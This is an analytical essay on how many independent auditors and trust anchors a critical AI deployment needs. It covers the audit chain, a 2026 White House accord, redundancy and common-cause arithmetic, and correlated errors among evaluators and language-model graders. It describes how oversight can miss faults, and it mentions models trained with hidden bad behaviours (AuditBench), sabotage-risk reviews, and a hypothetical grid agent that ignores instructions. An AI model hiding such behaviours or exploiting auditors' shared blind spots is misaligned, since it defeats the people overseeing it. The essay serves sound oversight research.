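# Single points of failure in third-party AI oversight: how many independent auditors and trust anchors a critical deployment needs

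## Who checks AI systems, and how one failure can undo the check

Third-party AI oversight is the examination of AI systems and their developers by outside organisations. A hospital, bank or utility that buys an AI system can seldom test it thoroughly, because the developer keeps many of the relevant details confidential and the buyer lacks the specialists to interpret them. The buyer therefore relies on someone else's conclusion, much as investors rely on the accountants who audit a company's books. The practice is still new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

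Relying on outsiders carries its own risk, because few organisations can do this work and a buyer may depend on just one of them without realising it. A single point of failure is one organisation, tool, key or facility whose failure alone makes a whole system of checks fail. The danger is greatest in a critical deployment, meaning the use of an AI system where a failure could cause deaths, large economic loss or the breakdown of an essential service. Using an AI system to operate a power grid is one example.

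### The chain from developer to user

People in the field use the names for outside checkers loosely, but the differences matter when something goes wrong. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or behaves differently when it appears to be under test. An evaluator may report only the results and leave others to decide whether they are good enough. An auditor examines a company's claims, systems and practices and concludes whether they meet stated criteria.

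Brundage and colleagues cut the field up a little differently. They use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of AI models and the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. An audit of a frontier developer, in their sense, does both, and the auditor gets deep access to information that the public cannot see. ("Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.)

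In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood objects that this conflates two jobs. Some work generates facts, such as measuring a model's dangerous capabilities, and some analyses existing evidence, such as reviewing a developer's own risk report. Shlegeris suspects that, in the period when AI is most dangerous, outsiders will generate only a small part of the facts that matter and the companies will report the rest. An auditor would then be several steps removed from the tests and measurements that support its conclusion. Whether or not separate organisations should do the two jobs, an auditor's conclusion can be no better than the facts it starts from, which somebody else often produced.

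A certifier issues a certificate when it judges that a product or organisation meets a standard. Buyers are more likely to see a certificate than an audit report. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells AI assurance, gives a recent example. The American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a package that combines an established type of examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and new tests every quarter.

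An accreditation body may check and approve auditors and certifiers. Desai's firm, Schellman, already provides accredited AI assurance. For deep audits of frontier developers, accreditation was still a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

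The accreditation body could itself be checked, and so could whoever checks it, but the chain has to end at a trust anchor, an organisation or cryptographic key that others accept without further proof. In computing, the anchor is often a key that belongs to a chip's manufacturer. That key lets the chip produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software it is running. A customer's computer can check the signature mathematically but has no comparable way to check that the manufacturer guarded the key well.

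These parties form a chain. A developer trains a model. Evaluators test it, auditors examine the developer, and certifiers issue certificates based on the findings, with an accreditation body vouching for the certifiers. Another company may then build a product on the model and sell it to the organisation that uses it, whose customers are affected by the results. Brundage and colleagues deliberately place their audits "upstream" in this chain, because a safety improvement in the model benefits every product built on it. They also consider an audit of a downstream company fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. An error near the top therefore affects many approvals at once, including those given by people who don't know of the organisation that made it.

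Audit results lose detail as they move down the chain. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Trade secrets and security are among the good reasons for this, but users at the end of the chain get the least evidence even though they often have the most to lose.

### Two ways a checker can fail

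A checker can miss a fault and approve an unsafe system. The evaluator may not have tested the behaviour that later does the damage, or the developer may have held something back. The examination can also be sound but too narrow. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a limited scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. A mistaken approval looks the same as a correct one until the accident.

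A checker can also become unavailable, and the consequences depend on how it happens. If an evaluator goes bankrupt, its past findings may still be true, but its scheduled tests do not take place. After a security breach, its past findings are in doubt because an intruder might have altered them or stolen the key used to sign them. If a certifier loses its accreditation, its certificates no longer satisfy buyers or regulators that require accreditation, even though the AI system has not changed.

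The developer can also withdraw access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically let outsiders see confidential information under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. They also have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some evaluators depend on this access and can quickly become unable to work without it. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood could survive being shut out because it depends little on official relationships with developers.

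Losing an evaluator causes problems sooner in AI than in accounting, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, while a set of annual accounts stays the same once the year is over. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions stop holding. That is sensible, but someone must be available to renew them. If the only evaluator has closed, the user must either switch the system off or run a version that nobody outside the developer has examined.

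One firm can fail in both ways, as Arthur Andersen did as auditor of the American energy company Enron. A reader commenting on Buck's post recalls that Andersen kept quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose, and that the fraud ran for years before it brought both companies down. The missed fault hurt Enron's investors, and Andersen's collapse forced its other clients, most of whom had no part in the fraud, to find a new auditor.

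Missed faults and unavailable checkers call for different remedies, which can work against each other. Closer examination helps catch missed faults, as does a second checker that uses a different method and can stop the deployment. If a checker becomes unavailable, it helps to have a substitute that already has the necessary access, staff and records, and an agreed period during which old approvals stay valid while the substitute takes over. But a substitute that starts examining the system only after the first checker collapses does not help catch faults the first one missed. Requiring approval from two evaluators will catch more faults, but it also doubles the number of organisations whose loss can halt the deployment. If either approval is enough, the service can continue when one evaluator drops out, but the developer can also proceed with approval from only the more lenient one. A requirement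 for "two auditors" does not specify which of these problems the second is meant to solve.

### What the companies have promised

Six of the largest American AI companies have committed themselves to one auditor each. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. (The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.)

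Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length from the accord, which provides for four layers of control. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and to have an internal team make sure those controls work. Each is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

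On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House issued a statement that set the dates. Reuters quotes the statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

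The deadline applies only to hiring the auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December commitment in full without an outsider having examined anything. The wording also changed between September and December. The September accord describes an "independent" auditor or evaluator that assesses whether controls work, while the December commitment is to an "external" auditor that monitors model safety. The change may only be shorthand, but an external firm is not necessarily independent. Desai had already complained in November that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would gain from stricter rules on this, though the gap she describes is real.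 The commitment also doesn't require a second auditor or prevent all six companies from hiring the same one.

The accord's measures are all voluntary. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did acknowledge that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

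It is not clear whom the companies can hire. METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests frontier models, is one of the best-known outside evaluators, but it wrote in an earlier post on the Alignment Forum that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything", or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It described its work as third-party evaluation, and as support for governments or other auditors who might run test procedures that METR designs.

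METR's work has since moved closer to auditing. Buck Shlegeris classes a METR review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as analysis of evidence. He counts METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* as both analysis and the generation of new facts. Three METR employees are also among the many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though contributing to that paper does not commit anyone's employer to it. Reviewing a company's claims about its own risks is a good part of what an auditor does, but it does not amount to a conclusion on the company's systems and practices as a whole. A customer who reads that METR tested a model should therefore not infer that METR approved the company.

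### An invented example: an AI agent on the power grid

In a fictional case, an electricity network operator wants an AI agent to schedule switching on its grid, which means deciding when to open and close the circuit breakers that route power and isolate lines for repair. The deployment is critical because a bad schedule could overload the lines still in service and black out a city, or send current into a line while a crew is working on it. The agent runs on a frontier model in a rented data centre. The operator has no staff who could test the model, so it asks the developer for evidence and receives four items.

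| Item | What the operator learns from it | The single party it rests on | If that party misses a fault | If that party becomes unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-behaviour evaluation | Whether the model deceived people or acted without permission in tests | One evaluator | An agent that ignores instructions in rare conditions controls the breakers | Nobody outside the developer tests the next version |
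| Security audit | Whether an attacker could steal or tamper with the model | One audit firm | An intruder uses a weakness that the auditor overlooked | The report ages and nobody renews it |
| Management-system certificate | Whether the developer has proper procedures for managing AI risk | One certifier, with one accreditation body behind it | The procedures exist only on paper | The certificate lapses or loses its standing |
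| Attestation | Whether the model now running is the one that the evaluator tested | One chip manufacturer's key | Someone swaps the model and the signature still looks valid | The operator cannot confirm which model is running |

The four items address different questions, so none can serve as a backup for another. The security auditor did not test how the model behaves, so it will not catch what the evaluator missed. The certifier looked at procedures and may never have used the model. The evaluation also depends on the attestation, because a favourable test result for one version is of little use if the operator cannot tell which model is running.

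The operator needs all four to hold, so every extra item adds another way to lose the approval. Suppose, for illustration, that each item independently has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance that all four last the year is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The operator then has nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one of them, even though no party looks especially fragile on its own.

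Some of these dependencies are easier to remove than others. The operator could arrange for a second security auditor if it had the money and the developer's consent. The dependence on attestation is harder to remove because the signing key sits inside the chip, so the operator would have to move the agent to different hardware to stop relying on the chip's manufacturer.

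## How much safety each extra checker adds

The electricity operator's evidence on each question comes from a single party. Suppose the operator can afford more audits of the question that worries it most, whether the agent will ever give a dangerous switching order. A second or third audit usually adds less safety than you would expect from the simplest arithmetic. If the operator uses a careless rule to combine the results, three audits can leave it worse off than one.

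Suppose the agent has a fault that, in rare circumstances, makes it send current into a line before the repair crew has left. Let q be the probability that an auditor approves the agent despite this fault. The calculations below use an assumed value of q = 0.2 to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Independent auditors and the rule for combining them

With one auditor, the faulty agent gets through 20% of the time. With two auditors and a veto rule, under which deployment stops if either objects, it gets through only if both miss the fault. If their errors are independent, so that one auditor missing the fault doesn't change the chance that the other does, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of the time. A third independent auditor lowers the rate to 0.2³, or 0.8%. In general, the rate is qⁿ for n independent auditors who each miss the fault with probability q. When q is 0.2, each new auditor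 removes four-fifths of the remaining risk.

If any one approval is enough, the operator stops the faulty agent only when all three auditors catch the fault, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. The agent gets through the other 48.8% of the time, more than twice as often as with a single auditor. The operator can end up with this rule without choosing it, if the developer commissions three audits and passes on only the most favourable.

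Auditors also raise false alarms, objecting to safe systems. If each does so 5% of the time, three auditors with vetoes stop a safe agent in 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of cases. A majority vote stops a safe agent much less often, because at least two auditors must raise a false alarm about it, but it also misses more faults. There are three ways for exactly two auditors to miss a fault, each with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%. Adding the 0.8% chance that all three miss it gives a 10.4% chance that a majority vote misses the fault.

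| Auditors and rule | Faulty agent gets through | Safe agent is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 20% | 5% |
| Two, veto rule | 4% | 9.8% |
| Three, veto rule | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three, two-of-three majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three, any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The majority vote is the only rule in the table that beats a single auditor in both columns, but vetoes may be better for the grid, where a missed fault could kill someone. By these figures, if one agent in ten has a serious fault, vetoes do less expected harm than a majority vote when a missed fault is more than about 13 times as harmful as a needless stop.

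A needless stop does less harm if the operator has something safe to fall back on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how Swedish State Railways controlled traffic around Gothenburg with two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A red signal delays passengers but rarely hurts them. The grid operator is in a similar position as long as it still employs people who can schedule switching by hand. If it has let them go, stopping the agent is itself a hazard.

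### When auditors miss the same faults

The multiplication above assumes that auditors fail independently. Auditors who run the same tests, or who trust the same document from the developer, may well miss the same faults. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because of something they share. The simplest way to quantify it is the beta-factor model, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes in a handbook for analysts of nuclear plant risk. The model attributes a share β of each component's failure probability to causes that make the whole group fail at once, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that affect only that component.

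Applied to auditors under a veto rule, β is the share of each auditor's misses that all the auditors have in common. A fault can then get past n auditors in two ways. The shared cause can blind all of them, with probability βq, or each can miss it separately, with probability ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

With β = 0.1, two percentage points of each auditor's 20% miss rate come from faults that every auditor misses, and the other 18 are independent. Two auditors together miss 0.02 + 0.18² = 5.2% of faults, and three miss 2.6%. The joint miss rate never falls below 2%, however many auditors the operator hires.

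With β = 0.5, the shared part is ten percentage points. Two auditors jointly miss 11% of faults and three miss 10.1%, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 10%. The second auditor is still worth having because it nearly halves the risk, but the third removes less than one percentage point. At this β, one auditor that missed only 10% of faults would match an unlimited number of the original ones.

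The formula is an approximation because it adds the probabilities of the two routes as if they could never occur together. It works well when q is small, and at q = 0.2 the error in these examples is about a tenth of a percentage point. But if each auditor missed 80% of faults and half of those misses were shared, the formula would give a 56% chance that two auditors both miss a fault, while the exact answer is 67%.

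The beta-factor model also assumes, more crudely, that a shared cause blinds either every auditor or none. In practice, two of the three might use the same test suite while the third uses its own. The NRC handbook says that plant operators have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with the Multiple Greek Letter model, which allows for such partial overlaps. It adds γ (gamma), the fraction of shared failures that reach a third component as well as a second. If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, three auditors jointly miss about 6% of faults instead of 10.1%. A third auditor therefore adds much more safety if it doesn't share the blind spots of the other two.

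The values of β here are illustrative. Estimating β for AI auditors would require giving several of them the same systems with known faults and recording which faults each one missed. The NRC can estimate its parameters because nuclear plants have long records of equipment failures, and one of its estimates uses data from 2006 to 2020. AI auditing is too young to have a record of that length. According to the handbook, the beta-factor model is still useful when information on common-cause failures is limited or missing, as it is for the operator.

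Auditors can also share false alarms, for instance if they all rely on a test that mistakes harmless behaviour for dangerous behaviour. If half of all misses and half of all false alarms are common to the group, three auditors with vetoes miss about 10% of faults and stop about 10% of safe agents, while a two-of-three majority misses about 13% and stops 2.7%. Vetoes still catch more faults, but their advantage has shrunk from nearly ten percentage points to three. If one agent in ten is faulty, vetoes are now the better choice only if a missed fault does more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless stop.

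### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known evidence on whether separate work produces independent errors comes from computer programming. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the proposal to 1978 and reports renewed interest now that language models make extra versions cheap. Proponents have always hoped that separate programmers would make different mistakes.

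Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

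Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same case. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Even students at different universities, who had never met, went wrong in the same places.

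Redundancy still helped, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that majority votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, a result that people who cite the experiment against redundancy tend to leave out. The published failure rates are about 700 per million for a single program and 40 per million for a group of three. With independent failures, the rate for a group of three would have been about one per million. Some groups of three also did worse than some single programs.

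The experiment drew sharp criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students' programming had been casual, the problem small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also said their own experiments had found few identical faults.

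Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about the quality of the programs. Their versions failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, made after the students had done their own testing. For their rival results, the critics counted identical faults, but the question was whether programs fail on the same input. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found many cases of this. They also cite a later NASA study of 20 programs, developed by methods close to those the critics favoured, which again rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, helped carry out that study.

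The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs, and auditing an AI system is a different kind of work. The experiment is good evidence that separate work does not guarantee independent errors, but the operator can't use it to choose a value for β.

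Comparing auditors' verdicts can reveal less than comparing programs' outputs. Two faulty programs may give different wrong answers, which shows that something is wrong, but two auditors who miss the same fault will both approve, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such coincidences should be expected even if the programmers don't copy each other, talk or share tools. Some cases are harder than others, so a case that one programmer fails on was probably a hard one, and the next programmer is more likely to fail on it too.

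The same reasoning works for auditors. Let θ (theta) be the difficulty of a fault, defined as the probability that an auditor picked at random would miss it. The average of θ over all faults is q. Two auditors who work separately both miss a given fault with probability θ², so their joint miss rate is the average of θ². A standard identity turns this into

joint miss rate for two = q² + variance of θ,

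where the variance measures how much difficulty differs from fault to fault. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard. Independence therefore requires every fault to be equally hard, which is difficult to believe of any real system.

Suppose that 80% of the agent's possible faults are easy and 20% are hard. An auditor misses each easy fault 5% of the time and each hard fault 80% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same q as before. But two auditors both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13% of faults, over three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Once one auditor has missed a fault, the chance that the other also misses it is 65%, not 20%.

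| Auditors, all with vetoes | Independent errors | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | Easy and hard faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

Every column starts from the same 20%, so the operator cannot tell how good a group of auditors will be from how good each one is. The last column has no floor, because each new auditor has a 20% chance of catching even a hard fault. It would have a floor if some faults were invisible to everyone (θ = 1). The beta-factor model is in effect the special case in which a fault is either invisible to all or equally hard for all.

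In this example, a majority vote of three auditors misses 18.5% of the faults, barely better than one auditor, and a majority vote of five misses 18.9%. If most auditors would miss a hard fault, enlarging the panel makes the majority more likely to miss it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their model, where adding program versions could eventually make a majority vote less reliable. In one of their examples, meeting a very demanding target took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

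### Choosing auditors that work differently

If separate auditors stumble over the same hard faults, the operator could look for an auditor that finds different faults hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. Each method gets its own difficulty for every fault, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The joint miss rate becomes

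joint miss rate = q_A × q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method to find also tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those faults tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independent auditors would.

In the operator's case, method A might test the agent in a simulated control room, and method B might inspect its training records and internal workings. Each still misses 20% of faults, with the same split into easy and hard. If the same faults are hard for both, the joint miss rate is 13%, as before. If half of each method's hard faults are also hard for the other, it falls to 7.4%. If none are, it falls to 1.75%, below the 4% for independent errors. An operator that can afford only two auditors gains far more by choosing two that tend to miss different faults than it would by adding a third that works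 like the others, which would only lower the rate from 13% to 10.3%.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming the best case, negative covariance, in a real application. They do expect different methods to overlap less than completely, so two equally good methods are likely to offer some gain over two copies of one. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar result for hardware, where components may fail together because they work in the same harsh conditions.

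Giving the second auditor a different method doesn't help if that method is bad enough. An auditor that missed 70% of all faults, easy and hard alike, would make errors unrelated to the first auditor's, but the pair would jointly miss 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of faults, slightly more than two ordinary auditors using the same method. Littlewood and colleagues show that mixing methods can also make the result worse when two out of three votes decide.

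Keeping checkers apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Auditors who are not allowed to confer could likewise all accept the same wrong description of what the agent is supposed to do.

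Different suppliers may use the same methods. The NRC handbook notes that equipment from different manufacturers may share a design. It also records that in 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, backup water pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines failed from the same cause, a problem with the packing that seals the pumps.

One way to make the checkers differ is to add a check that isn't an audit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes surrounding AI components with simpler systems that guard them while they run, ending in conventional engineering that people can fully analyse. For the grid, this might be an interlock that refuses to energise a line while a crew's safety lock is on it. If the interlock blocks half of the faults that get past the auditors, it cuts a 10% miss rate to 5%, which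 another auditor with the same blind spots could not do.

Measuring the joint miss rate would be better than inferring it from how different the auditors seem, but the number of trials needed grows quickly as the target rate falls. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that a pair of auditors jointly misses no more than 1% of faults would take about 460 planted faults, each caught by at least one of the two. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for the extreme reliability that aircraft software needs.

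### Counting dishonest and missing auditors

The probabilities so far describe honest mistakes. A bribed auditor, or one whose signing key has been stolen, may approve a system it should stop. Designers of fault-tolerant computer systems assume that at most f participants are bad, then calculate how many participants they need in total for the system to work correctly whatever the bad ones do.

The weakest requirement is that at least one checker is honest. If up to f checkers may be bad, this takes f + 1 checkers. Under a veto rule, the honest checker can then stop the deployment, but any bad checker can also block a safe system indefinitely.

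An operator can keep up to f dishonest auditors from forcing or blocking an approval by hiring 2f + 1 auditors and requiring a quorum of f + 1, a majority, to agree. Every quorum includes at least one honest auditor, so the dishonest ones can't approve anything by themselves. They can't block an approval by themselves either, because there are enough honest auditors to form a quorum without them.

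Both rules assume that everyone sees the same votes. The computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that reaching agreement takes 3f + 1 participants if they must pass messages among themselves, with no trusted go-between and no signatures.

To tolerate f dishonest auditors, 2f + 1 auditors are too few, as a case with three auditors and one dishonest one shows. Auditor A tells auditor B that it approves the agent, but auditor C tells B that A reported an objection to C. Either A gave B and C different answers or C is lying about what A said. B can't tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. With a fourth auditor, B gets another report of what A said and can go with the majority.

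If signatures cannot be forged, C would have to produce A's signed objection to claim that A objected. If messages also arrive within a known time, the participants no longer need 3f + 1. An operator that collects signed reports directly from its auditors can therefore use the smaller numbers. The 3f + 1 requirement still applies, even with signatures, if, for example, several organisations jointly maintain a register of valid approvals and messages may be delayed indefinitely.

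Missing auditors are simpler to count. To keep k opinions after losing f providers, the operator needs k + f at the start.

| What the operator wants | Auditors needed | If f = 1 | If f = 2 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one honest checker | f + 1 | 2 | 3 | One honest objection is enough to stop the deployment |
| An honest majority | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | Everyone sees the same votes |
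| Agreement by messages alone | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | No trusted go-between and no signatures |
| Two opinions left after losses (k = 2) | k + f | 3 | 4 | The others are ready to work and do not fail for the same reason |

The f in these rules is a limit on the number of bad auditors, and that limit has to be justified. If three auditors store their signing keys with the same company, a single theft there could compromise all three, even though the arrangement may appear to protect against one bad auditor. The rules also treat honest auditors as always right, but in the operator's example each honest auditor misses a fifth of faults.

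An operator that wants two honest auditors still at work after one auditor has turned dishonest and another has gone out of business needs to start with four. With a veto rule, the two remaining honest auditors together miss 4% of faults if their errors are independent, and 11% if half of their misses are shared.

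## Why separate evaluators can miss the same fault

An electricity operator that hires two evaluators with different owners and offices can still get little more than one independent opinion. The beta-factor formula quantifies the overlap between evaluators but doesn't explain its causes. In AI evaluation, much of the overlap comes from sensible practices such as reusing each other's tests, letting language models mark the answers, working from documents the developer provides and recruiting from the same small field.

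### Shared tests, documents and people

Test software takes a lot of work to build, so evaluators share it. One free tool, Petri, has a language model hold long conversations with the model under test and flag anything worrying. It comes with a list of starting scenarios, and an evaluator short of time will probably use it unchanged.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how this can affect an investigation. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden bad behaviours, and had a language model investigate them. In some runs the investigator could read Petri's findings from 106 default scenarios, and in others it could only talk to the model. When models gave way to users who were wrong, the investigator identified the fault in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's findings and 17 without. But when models withheld information because a user might harm animals,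 its successes fell from 60 runs without the findings to 37 with them.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited success to its default scenarios, which mostly give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Two human evaluators who both start from the default scenarios could easily miss the same fault.

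The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether 17 text models would admit to being AI. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, and the choice of model only 10–18%. If two evaluators draw on the same narrow set of questions, a model that happens to respond well to their wording will pass both evaluations.

Auditors can also miss the same fault because they rely on the same developer documents. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. Suppose the grid agent once tried to energise a line too early in a trial, and the developer's incident log leaves this out. Every auditor who relies on the log will miss it, however carefully they read. The omission could be an honest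 mistake, since the engineer who kept the log may have thought the event was a fault in the simulator.

Separate evaluators can also miss the same fault because they all lack the expertise to spot it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't have. If neither of the operator's evaluators employs a power engineer, both may approve a switching schedule that anyone with control-room experience would reject.

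People who do have the skills often learned them in the same places. AuditBench has eleven authors, of whom ten were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and six had also helped to build Petri. They deserve credit for publishing their own tool's weak spots. But when one developer's researchers build many of the methods that outsiders use, those outsiders may adopt that developer's assumptions about what can go wrong.

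Such assumptions make up a threat model, a list of the harms that a tester looks for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. A common list makes audits easier to compare, but auditors who use it can all miss the same harms. For example, if several neighbouring networks use the same agent, all the copies might shift load at the same moment. Auditors who each test one copy for unintended behaviour could all find nothing wrong with it.

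### Language models that make the same mistakes

A large evaluation produces more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators often use a language model to judge whether the behaviour in each one was acceptable. Two evaluators could choose grader models from different companies, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

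*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a second set of about 14,000. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the first set, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong options. On the second set, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice.

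Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Measures of agreement need some care, because good models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

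similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree no more than this, and a positive score means that they make similar mistakes. CAPA also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

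In one study, nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because a good model will resemble a good grader, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

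*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes how much of this similarity is real. (Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study with Kim.) Two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. Once Jo and colleagues accounted for differences in difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and, for some pairs, became slightly negative.

Their method also has a weakness. It infers difficulty from the models' results, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. They demonstrate this with OpenAI's models. When they analysed those alone, the correlation nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They don't settle whether the models in the smaller of Kim's two collections make similar mistakes for any reason other than difficulty. In the larger one, they find some shared structure, which seems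 to correspond to who built the models and how.

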